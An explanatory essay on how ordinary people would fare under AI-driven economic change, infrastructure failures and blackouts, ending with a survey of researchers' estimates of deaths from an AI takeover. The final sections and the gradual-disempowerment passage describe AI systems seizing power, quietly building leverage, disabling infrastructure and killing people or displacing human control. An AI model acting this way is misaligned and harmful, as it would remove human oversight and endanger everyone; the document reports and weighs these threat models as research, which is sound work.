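Several governments already get much of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the rich countries of the OECD, taxes on company profits brought in only 11.5% of government revenue on average in 2022, so these countries would have to change a lot to resemble an oil state.

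States that live on resource income have a mixed record of providing for their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Oman's sultan built up public services, and between 1971 and 2010 deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

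Eibl and Hertog think rulers mostly share the money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who shares out of fear can go back to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones might leave rulers with nothing to fear.

Norway shares its oil wealth without any such threat. Its public fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. A 3% return would give each person $9,000 a year, enough to cover everything Pavel spends. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

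Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion and where 73.5% of people live on less than $2.15 a day. This is weaker evidence because most of those minerals are still in the ground and the country has been through terrible wars.

The oil states suggest that institutions matter more than incentives, at least for a few decades. That is good news for Joan if she lives in a well-run democracy. But the comparison is limited, because no country has yet been able to do without its people altogether. Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, and gets most of its revenue from things other than oil.

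### People whom states support already

Rich democracies spend a great deal on people who don't work. They pay pensions to the old and benefits to people with severe disabilities, some of whom have never had a job and never will. If governments cared only about the return on their money, they would have cut these payments long ago.

It is hard to judge how far this counts against Drago and Laine. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and working people support pensions partly because they expect to get one. People with severe disabilities have much less political power, so support for them is better evidence that voters act from decency. But in all these cases, most people work and pay to support a minority who don't. If most people needed support, a few companies and their owners would be paying for it.

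If AI shifts income from wages to profits, public support per person could fall even as the economy grows. For example, suppose a country produces 100 units of output, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, which raises 24 units, and a fifth of the population relies on the state. Then AI doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 20 and profits rise to 180. The same tax rates now raise 33 units. If four-fifths of the population now relies on the state, there is about a third as much revenue for each of them as before. To keep support per person at its old level, the government would have to raise the tax on profits to 50%.

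So the money would exist, but it wouldn't reach Joan without a large change in tax law. Todd is fairly optimistic that governments would make it. He points out that the United States already taxes about 30% of its output and spends much of that on welfare. If wages collapsed while a few people became trillionaires, the political pressure to tax them would be enormous, but an authoritarian government could ignore it, or one company could become too powerful for any government to control. The existing tax system would also help less than he suggests, because it takes much of its revenue from wages.

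Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, worked out which taxes would be enough to keep displaced workers from becoming worse off. In their model, wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, rise in line with output for doctors and teachers, and rise faster still for the engineers who build AI. A tax on the engineers can keep the displaced workers' consumption where it was before AI. The tax rate rises at first because the displaced workers' wages are falling, then declines as the engineers become so rich that a small share of their pay is enough. Keeping the displaced workers' share of total income steady would require a tax rate that kept rising as AI improved.

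Jackson and Kanik found that if one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so a tax on profits alone can't compensate them until later. Joan would therefore need help most before the tax raised enough money. Their model also makes redistribution look easier than it is, because it assumes that people never work less or leave the country when their pay is taxed.

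### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain why people might lose control gradually, without any AI system plotting to take over. Markets and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed customers and staff, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI systems took over each of these roles, people would lose influence over both.

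Today, a government that ignores an election result risks officials refusing its orders, workers striking and soldiers refusing to fire on crowds. If AI systems did all these jobs, elections could continue as before, but only the government's willingness to respect the results would make them count. Laws might also become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, so voters, judges and ministers would all rely on AI systems to tell them what a law meant and what would happen if they changed it.

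Pavel could lose his house without anyone breaking the law, because his legal ownership would protect him only until someone had a more profitable use for the land. The council's planning software calculates that the land would be worth far more as part of a solar farm. His property tax rises to match the new value, and he can't pay it. He appeals, another system confirms the calculation, and the council buys the house at the market price. He votes against the council, but every candidate has advice that the town would go bankrupt without the solar farm.

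Kulveit and colleagues stress that losing influence in one area makes people more likely to lose it in another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to push for looser laws, which would let them replace more people. If AI systems also write most of the news and become many people's closest companions, people might stop wanting the influence they have lost.

This argument is mostly theoretical, and several parts of it are open to doubt. The remaining owners and ministers are also human, so they would have reason to stop the process before it reached them. If AI systems faithfully served the people who used them, Pavel could ask his own system what the council was doing and how to organise his neighbours against it. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that answers to individual users in this way. But the council would probably have a better system than Pavel, and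 a town that gave up the solar farm would have less money than the next town.

Strikes and votes give people like Joan and Pavel the most power while employers and governments still need people. A law that gave everyone a share of AI wealth would therefore be easier to win before most workers had lost their jobs.

### Proposals by late 2026

Politicians proposed several such laws in 2026, but none was in force by the start of December. The largest proposal, from the American senator Bernie Sanders, would require any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales to make a one-time transfer of half its stock to a public fund. Sanders valued the fund at nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). It would pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for every American. If the companies grew, the gains would go to health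 care, education and housing. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and could use its shareholder votes to block harmful decisions by the companies.

A thousand dollars is half a month's pay for Joan. Paying every American the $24,000 a year she spends would cost about $8 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the country produces. The fund's shares would have to become about 23 times as valuable for its 5% to cover that. That might happen in an industrial explosion, but Joan would need the money well before then.

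The fund might also have to sell shares to pay a dividend in its early years, because AI companies tend to reinvest what they earn. Another difficulty is that companies would have to split their AI business from the rest, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The magazine objected that the public would come to depend on the success of companies that were taking people's jobs and building data centres that people did not want nearby, and it expected the bill to struggle to pass.

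The idea is popular, however. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reported that most Americans favoured making AI companies hand over half their stock. President Trump has talked about the government owning part of the companies, and in April OpenAI proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might see public ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble in making a profit. A government that owned half of a company would be reluctant to let it fail.

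Public funds of this sort work on a smaller scale. Sanders cited the funds in Norway and Alaska as precedents for his plan (Common Dreams, *Sanders Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Would Give US Public 'Direct Ownership Stake'*). Alaska's fund, which grew out of oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. In Britain, Byrne (2026), a member of parliament, called in *A Piece of the Machine* for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for building the machines as well as share the wealth from them.

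*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would instead tax the work that AI does. Tokens are the small pieces of text in which companies measure and sell their models' output. If AI caused mass unemployment, the tax would pay for jobs in building homes and infrastructure and in looking after children and old people. This would suit Pavel, who already works on building sites, and it could give Joan a job in a care home. The state would be paying their wages, so the wages would be a form of public support and would last only as long as voters were willing to fund them. The rate would also be hard to set, because the cost of a given amount of AI work falls so fast that a fixed tax per token could be trivial one year and larger than the token's price a few years later.

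Anthropic plans to give 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which might make direct payments to people harmed by AI. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. At the company's latest valuation of $965 billion, the initial 5% is worth about $48 billion, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Eljött a pillanat, amikor az AI-laboroknak is fizetniük kell a gazdasági sokkokért?* (2026). Divided among all Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $140 each. The company hasn't yet settled how the fund will be run or how it will pay money out, and Portfolio calls the plan a weighty promise but not yet a finished compensation system.

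The form of a payment could matter as much as its size. A later government can cut a yearly dividend by changing a law, but it would find it harder to take back shares that people held in their own names. However, someone with only two months' savings might already have sold those shares to pay the rent.

### Which country a person belongs to

All these plans pay citizens or residents of a particular country. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) therefore advised people to get citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or one of its close allies. If most income came from public payments, people's citizenship could matter more to their income than their skills.

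Few people with ordinary jobs could follow this advice. Todd guessed that someone who arrived in the US on a work visa might apply for citizenship after five to seven years, if nothing went wrong, and said he wasn't doing it himself because it was too great a sacrifice. Joan and Pavel would have trouble getting a work visa, since countries mostly give them to people with scarce skills. Getting one would be even harder once AI did the work. Laine points out that rich countries accept immigrants largely because their labour is useful. A country that paid every resident $24,000 a year would also have a strong reason to keep newcomers out.

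Citizenship of a rich country doesn't guarantee support, either. The United States has the most valuable AI companies but might choose not to share the proceeds widely. Norway, which has no comparable AI industry, has a large fund invested in companies around the world and a history of sharing its wealth. If humans stayed in control, a Norwegian cleaner might do better than an American one. However, moving to a country takes years, and an election can change its willingness to share in that time.

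People in poor countries would be in the weakest position. The reader who argued with Levin said that a country with no major AI companies to tax could afford only a much smaller basic income. Many countries have also grown richer by selling cheap labour abroad, first in clothing factories and later in call centres. AI could quickly eliminate the office jobs.

Physical work might last longer in poor countries than in rich ones. If a robot costs about $2.40 an hour to run, an employer saves a lot by replacing an American who earns $30 an hour, but nothing by replacing someone who earns $1 an hour. Robots abroad would still hurt workers in poor countries, because a fully automated shirt factory in Texas could take orders from a factory in Bangladesh. People who work their own land would at least have food, as long as they could keep the land. They might also gain a lot from cheap AI that could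 diagnose an illness or teach a child, since many of them have no doctor or decent school nearby.

A government without its own AI companies can still bargain with foreign ones if it has something they need. Malaysia, a middle-income country, has electricity, land and water for data centres. By November 2026 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund that might pay dividends to Malaysians, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. The government hadn't decided where the fund's money would come from or who would qualify. Anwar said the country already set conditions for foreign investors. Google, which is investing $15 billion there, has agreed to train 1,000 people and spend 600 million ringgit on water supplies, roughly 1% of its investment.

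Countries with little to offer the AI companies would depend on gifts. Laine thinks that if growth were extreme enough, even a small fraction of American billionaires' wealth could end poverty everywhere. On present figures, it would take a much larger fraction. If the United States set up the Sanders fund and shared its dividend with the whole world, each person would get about $43 a year, which is 20 days' income for someone living on $2.15 a day.

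## What happens to people when digital systems fail

A benefit payment helps Joan only if it reaches her bank account and the supermarket's card reader works. Both depend on digital systems, as do her supplies of water, food and medicine. A storm, a faulty update, a hostile state or AI agents pursuing their own aims could stop these systems. The effect on a household depends less on the cause than on how many systems stop and how long engineers take to restart them.

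### How one failure causes others

If only card payments fail, Joan still has light, running water and a working fridge, and a shop may let her pay cash. If the phone and data networks fail, card payments fail too, because a card reader has to contact a bank. If the electricity fails, almost everything else stops within hours or days. A national power cut would have a "domino effect" on water, communications and transport, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

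Repairs can also stall when failed systems depend on each other. Engineers need phones and data links to restart a grid, but phone masts and data centres need power from the grid. *The consequences of large-scale blackouts* describes how a failure in one system can spread to the other and slow the recovery of both. Hospitals have diesel generators, but somebody has to deliver the diesel, and most filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity.

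In *What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 study for the German parliament, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues examined how a power cut lasting at least two weeks across several German states would affect society as a whole.

Trains stop at once with passengers inside, and landline phones go dead. Mobile phones work a little longer, but a surge of calls overloads the masts, and then their backup power runs out. Cash machines stop. Joan's building would lose its water as soon as the electric pump stopped, even if the street main still had pressure. Most waterworks can keep running for only a few hours, so taps on the ground floor might fail next. Places where water flows downhill from a reservoir keep some supply, and Germany has 5,200 emergency wells.

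Within a day, most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies have closed, and care homes and dialysis centres are sending patients to hospital. Most people have stopped driving because they can't get fuel. Shops sell out within days. The warehouses that supply them hold plenty of food, but most of it is frozen or chilled, and few warehouses have backup power for more than two days. Toilets block. People cook and light their homes with open flames, so fires become more likely as fire brigades run short of water.

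By the end of the first week, insulin, blood products and dialysis fluid are scarce. Petermann and colleagues expected very large numbers of people to die or fall ill at this stage unless help came from outside the region. These are expert judgements, not tested with a model, and the study is old. Dependence on digital systems has grown in some ways since 2011, when hardly any Germans paid with a phone or had an electronic prescription.

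In the study, banks could go on sending each other payments for a long time, using backup power or computers in another region. Joan's wage might therefore arrive on the usual day, provided the insurer could still send its payroll instructions, but she would have no way to spend it. Someone already on a state benefit would be in much the same position. Someone who lost their work because of the outage would be worse off, since they would have to make a new claim while the benefit office's website and phone lines were down. Pavel sometimes gets his pay in banknotes, but the farmer has to fetch them from a bank, and many branches would close after a few days.

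Automation could make such a week harder. An insurer with 42 claims clerks can go back to paper for a while. If software had replaced Joan and her colleagues, the insurer would have nobody left who knew how to do the work.

The harm depends mostly on how quickly the grid is restored. After a total failure in Britain, small areas would get some power within hours and much of the country within a few days, according to an older edition of the national risk register, the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*. Full restoration could take up to seven days, and restoring critical services could take months if the failure had damaged equipment. A stricter standard takes effect on 31 December 2026. Its targets are to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days, according to *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2025) from NESO, the British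 grid operator.

Those targets assume that nothing is working against the engineers. After a loss of control, AI systems might still be running on the computers that manage the grid, and engineers would have to clean or replace these first. (AI systems that set out to kill people would be a different problem.)

### Ten hours without power in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years. It affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Many homes had power again after about ten hours. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

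Officials counted eight deaths, four of them from substitutes for mains power, such as generators that give off carbon monoxide or candles that start fires.

The real number of deaths was probably much higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout, allowing for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19. Over the day of the blackout and the two days after it, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (95% interval 28 to 300), a rise of 2.4%. Women aged 85 and over accounted for about 98 of these. In Portugal, the estimate was six extra deaths (interval 65 fewer to 73 more), so the blackout may have had no effect on deaths there.

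*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar but less certain earlier estimate for Spain of 147 excess deaths, with an interval that included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been frail enough to have died within days anyway.

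The study found no clear link between a region's wealth and its extra deaths. Regional averages can hide large differences between households, so this is weak evidence about how poor people fared. Over ten hours, though, age and illness seem to have mattered more than money. Joan would have had to climb nine flights of stairs and throw away some food.

Mild weather that day probably saved lives. During the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, deaths from causes other than accidents rose by about 25%, according to research cited by Konstantinoudis and Riou. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days.

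### The outages of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, several digital services failed even though almost everywhere still had electricity. On 20 October, a power problem at one London data centre disrupted 38 Google Cloud services, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Customers of Revolut, an online bank, had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe, and the bank had another outage a week later.

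In November, Microsoft's email and office software failed for about 24 hours, affecting 74 countries and territories. Canadian hospitals lost their email, and a British trade union described a "serious impact" on health care. CityNews dates the start to 12 November, while KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* gives 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded American flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for its customers and for people sending them money. Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency had failures on 17 November.

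The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reported that the US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. (Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.) The official explanations were ordinary, such as a bad update at Apple and overloaded old equipment at the aviation agency. AI may have contributed indirectly, because AI tools are finding many security flaws and organisations hurrying to fix them can introduce new faults.

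Americans sent nearly six million problem reports to the website Downdetector in one week, according to TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026). Most of them lost some time or missed a flight. Someone who kept all their money with Revolut might have been unable to buy dinner, but a card from another bank or a €20 note would have solved the problem.

These failures are so broad because many services share the same suppliers. Findlay Whitelaw of the security firm Exabeam told TechRadar that many everyday services depend on a handful of cloud, identity and payment platforms. If AI agents disabled one of those platforms for a month, Joan could lose access to her bank, her pharmacy and her employer's systems on the same morning.

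### Months without power in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's electricity grid in September 2017. More than two in five of the island's roughly 3.3 million people lived below the US poverty line. The last homes waited about 11 months for power. By the end of 2017, households in a survey led by Harvard researchers had gone an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without running water and 41 without a mobile phone signal.

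Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected had died in Puerto Rico by the end of February 2018, after Hurricane Maria. That is about one person in 1,100, compared with about one in 290,000 in Spain after the 2025 blackout. The storm also tore off roofs and blocked roads, so not every death was due to the power cut. But families surveyed by Harvard researchers attributed about a third of deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care, which a long power cut could cause without a storm.

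Deaths rose most, and stayed high longest, in Puerto Rico's poorest municipalities. Remote homes tended to wait longest for electricity, because a repair crew can reconnect thousands of people in a city in the time it takes to reach one mountain village. Puerto Ricans could at least get generators, fuel and food from the mainland, or fly there.

Venezuela's blackout of March 2019 was shorter, lasting most of a week in much of the country, but it shows how payments can fail in a poor country. Inflation had made banknotes almost worthless, so people bought nearly everything by card. When the card readers stopped working, most people could shop only if they had US dollars. Looters emptied hundreds of shops in Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city. Patients' groups reported that people who needed dialysis had died, but the government denied this.

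Looting on that scale isn't inevitable. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, studies blackouts after hurricanes and is sceptical of the common fear that a long outage would cause widespread riots. Part of the difference may be that Venezuelans were already short of food and had little trust in their government before the power failed.

### Food after a long or worldwide failure

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group, studies how people could eat after catastrophes much larger than these. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled how food reaches people through five systems: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. They checked the model against the Venezuelan blackouts, then applied it to the United States.

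If the American grid recovered within weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone as long as they shared the food fairly. If recovery took a year, there could be famine.

Fair sharing is hard to achieve. Suppose a city has 2,000 calories a day for each person, which is just about enough. If the better-stocked half eats 2,800, the other half gets 1,200 and slowly starves. Joan, with a small kitchen and two months' pay she can't withdraw, would probably be in the hungrier half unless the city rationed food.

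Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, asked how much farms could grow if the whole world lost its electricity and industry. They divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across and estimated how yields depend on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. Their model has this form:

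ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is the amount of one input or a feature of the climate or soil, and each b measures the effect of the matching x. Because of the logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing fertiliser cut a yield by 30% and losing irrigation cut it by 20%, losing both would leave 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the yield.

In the first year, farmers rely on existing stocks. The world's diesel reserves are equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes a year, so tractors keep running. Electric irrigation pumps stop, and farmers have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. From the second year, these stocks are gone, and people and cattle do the work. Manure is then the only source of added nitrogen. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one animal for every five hectares, each producing about 40 kg of nitrogen a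 year. That provides 8 kg per hectare, while many European wheat farmers now use well over 100 kg.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most in places with the most industrial farming. From the second year, they fall by almost 48% in North America and about 44% in Europe, with losses of up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, they fall by about 26%, with little difference between the two phases.

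Global food reserves last four to seven months. If harvests fell by 30% in the first year and 45% in the second, the world would be short by 3.6 months' worth of food in the first year and 5.4 in the second. If people kept eating as before, they would use up the reserves in the second year. They could make the reserves last much longer by eating the maize and soybeans that now go to animals, and the study assumes that they would slaughter most livestock.

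These yields are probably too high. Moersdorf and colleagues had no data on seeds, for example. Most maize farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, and seed saved from those plants may do badly. Farmers who have always used tractors would also have to learn to work with animals, most of which are not trained to pull a plough. An earlier study put the fall in yields at 60%. The model also assumes that lorries or carts can still carry some food to the cities, which is doubtful for a city of three million.

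Other ALLFED research is far more hopeful. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that methods that don't rely on industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could also have water, sanitation, shelter, basic medicine and transport in the short and medium term. According to *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*, the group has since studied practical substitutes, such as cars that generate electricity from wood gas.

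The hopeful studies estimate what people could do if they organised themselves quickly and knew which methods to use. Moersdorf and colleagues come closer to estimating what would happen on existing farms. A starving city might have enough edible leaves around it to keep everyone alive, but that helps Joan only if somebody knows how to extract the nutrients, has the equipment and can bring her the food.

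### The clerk, the labourer and the farmer

Achieng, a third invented person, is a good test of whether less connected people would do better when digital systems fail. She farms one hectare in western Kenya with her husband and three children. They grow maize and beans, fetch water from a spring and cook on wood. She buys hybrid seed and some fertiliser every year. Her brother in Nairobi sends her money by phone, and a shopkeeper in the village turns it into cash.

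During the first week of a blackout, Achieng is by far the safest of the three because her water, fuel and food don't depend on the grid. Pavel has his stove and vegetable plot, but his taps might stop. Joan has no water, lift or heating, and only the food in her kitchen.

Achieng would notice the loss of the phone network, because her savings are on her phone. The economists Jack and Suri found that a bad harvest or an illness reduced spending by about 7% in Kenyan households without mobile money. Spending hardly fell in households with it, because relatives sent help. A long network failure would take away that protection and leave her without the cash for next season's fertiliser.

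Suppose she normally harvests 1,500 kg of maize. A family of five needs about 1,065 kg a year if each person eats 2,100 calories a day, nearly all from maize. If her yield fell by 26%, the African average in the model, she would have 1,110 kg, enough to feed the family but with almost nothing left to sell or plant. If it fell by 40%, the maize would last ten months. Her brother might also come home from Nairobi with his wife and two children, and nine people would finish even 1,110 kg in seven months.

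The African estimate is also the least reliable part of the study. Moersdorf and colleagues had to discard many African squares for lack of data, and their model overestimates yields where they are already low. Farms that use little fertiliser have less to lose, but they also produce less to begin with. Many small farmers buy food for part of the year, so the village would suffer if traders stopped coming.

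Illness could be more dangerous to Achieng's family than hunger. Her clinic's malaria drugs and vaccines come from abroad, and foreign donors often pay for them. If these supplies stopped, a child with malaria who would have recovered after three days of cheap tablets might die. Joan has several hospitals within a few miles, and her government can send soldiers with water tankers. But Britain's planners expect that the usual response might not be enough if hundreds of thousands of people lost their water or an outage lasted weeks, and that the authorities might consider evacuation.

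Pavel comes somewhere between them. If his vegetable plot measures 100 square metres and he plants all of it with potatoes, he might harvest 250 kg. That would feed him for about 80 days, provided the blackout started after the harvest. His work would be in great demand once the tractors stopped, because farms would need many people who can dig, carry and pick all day. He might be paid in food. But the smoke from his wood heating is bad for his asthma, and the nearest hospital may be an hour away by car.

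The claim that poorer people would cope better is mostly wrong. Relying less on machines does help, above all in the first weeks, but Pavel and Achieng have this advantage because they have land and a way to cook, not because they have little money. Someone as poor as Pavel who rented a room in Joan's building would have all of her problems and no savings. UK Climate Risk, an assessment of the dangers climate change poses to Britain, finds that infrastructure failures do the most harm where people have the fewest emergency reserves, poor housing and inflexible jobs. The pattern of deaths in Puerto Rico fits this finding.

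Money is most useful when the failure is local, because a rich family can drive to a hotel in a region that still has power. If the whole world lost electricity for a year, their bank balance would buy very little, and Achieng's hectare of land might be more useful than Joan's pension.

### What governments advise people to keep at home

In March 2025, the European Union advised households to prepare to look after themselves for at least 72 hours. On its Prepare website, the British government recommends 2.5 to 3 litres of drinking water per person per day, or 10 litres to cover cooking and washing as well. It also suggests food that needs no cooking, a torch and a battery or wind-up radio. Broadcasters tend to have good backup power, so people with a radio may still get news when phones and the internet stop working.

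Official advice on cash has become more specific. In May 2025, the Dutch central bank recommended keeping €70 for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days of essentials. In Australia, the NSW Government's *What is an outage* recommends preparing for long outages by having prescription medicines, fuel in the car, and cash in case electronic payments fail.

Three days of supplies would have been ample in Spain. In a total power failure in Britain, they would run out two days before the new deadline for fully restoring power. In Puerto Rico, they would have covered less than 4% of the time the average household spent without electricity up to the end of 2017.

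Joan could afford to prepare for a longer disruption. A month's food for one person is about 60,000 calories, or 17 kg of rice, pasta and lentils, and might cost $50. Water is harder to store, because even the minimum of 3 litres a day comes to 90 litres a month, and she would need more to cook the rice. She could take some up in the lift beforehand, but it would fill much of her kitchen. She would also need a safe way to cook, since a camping stove in a closed room could kill her. Tinned food would be easier, though heavier and more expensive.

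Cash would help her for as long as shops had something to sell. At the Dutch rate of about €23 a day, she would need €700 for a month, which is a large part of her savings to keep in cash. A week's worth seems more sensible, because shops might be empty after a week of serious blackout.

Pavel should probably spend his first few dollars on medicine. A standard reliever inhaler holds 200 puffs, so one spare lasts him 50 days if he needs four a day.

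## How many people would survive an AI takeover

Stored food and medicine help people last until engineers restore the old systems. After an AI takeover nobody would restore them, and whether Joan, Pavel and Achieng lived would depend mainly on what the AI systems did. There are no death records to estimate from, as there are for blackouts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and the same is true of the death toll of a takeover. Any percentage given for that toll is a personal judgement, even if it is partly based on calculation.

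AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill about 50% of the people alive at the time, and that there is a 25% chance it would kill everyone. The 50% is an average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It could mean an even chance of everyone or nobody dying, or the certain death of half of humanity. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

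He defines death and extinction broadly. He counts Joan as dead if an AI rewires her brain so thoroughly that she becomes a different person, or copies it into a computer when she wouldn't have wanted that. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years, but he has said he imagines most of the deaths happening within the first few years.

### Three ways a takeover could kill people

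AI systems might kill large numbers of people in the struggle for power, either to improve their chances of winning or to remove people who could threaten them afterwards. Failed takeover attempts could kill many people too. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to kill more, since a very powerful one could be sure of winning without much violence. He guesses that the struggle would kill about a quarter of people on average, though the true figure could be almost nobody or the majority.

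One reason Greenblatt doesn't give a higher estimate of deaths is that human coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population. A reader objected that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule, which an AI would not need. Greenblatt answered that a ruler who lives on mineral wealth needs very few citizens either, and that keeping a coup bloodless is often the best way to win it. Indiscriminate killing provokes resistance, so an AI that could build up power quietly would have a reason to avoid it.

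People could also die as a by-product of industrial expansion, even if the AI systems were not hostile to anyone. If machines went on building more machines after the takeover, and nobody could stop them, their waste heat or pollution might make the planet unlivable. Power stations might replace Pavel's town, or the summers there might become too hot to survive.

Finally, an AI might have a motive to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. AI training data is full of material about people, so a system could come out of training with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people alive now. He gives this motive an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

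### Whether a little concern would be enough

In this debate, an AI "cares" about people if its choices give some weight to their survival. The word implies nothing about feelings.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an all-powerful AI that gave no weight to people would kill them. It could use the energy in plants and animals. If it collected the sun's light for itself, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one such system might also build another, which could become a rival. Soares also uses the example of horses. Many of the horses that remain in the age of the car are kept because some people enjoy having them around.

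Greenblatt agrees that complete indifference would be fatal, but thinks very little concern would be enough to prevent that. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI with long-term aims would lose almost nothing from a short delay. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are slowly moving out of reach, and an AI that set out later could reach slightly fewer of them. If it could go on gathering resources for ten billion years, starting a month late would reduce its total by roughly one part in 100 billion. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI systems could eventually use, which is like a person with $100,000 losing well under a hundredth of a cent.

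Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had made a similar case in a reply to Soares's post. He estimated that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of what the world produces is about $100 a year, and societies spend more than that on things such as protecting wild places or honouring gods that most of them doubt exist. Christiano thought that most minds have messy preferences, and that an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways. He thought the chance of this could be as low as 50%, but not 10%. He put the chance of a takeover killing billions of people at about 50%, not 99%, and complained that Soares had explained poorly why it wasn't 1%.

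Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that was truly indifferent. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which wouldn't save anyone now alive. Another commenter answered his point about rivals by saying that an AI could assign several AI guards to every person on Earth and still use far less than a trillionth of its resources.

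Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky give a fuller answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's caring about people would protect them only if it cared in exactly the right way. Even people who want to preserve nature might alter the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter humans.

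Yudkowsky and Soares give three illustrations, not predictions, of what might happen if an AI that had taken over devoted a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that worms are people too and build a paradise for them.

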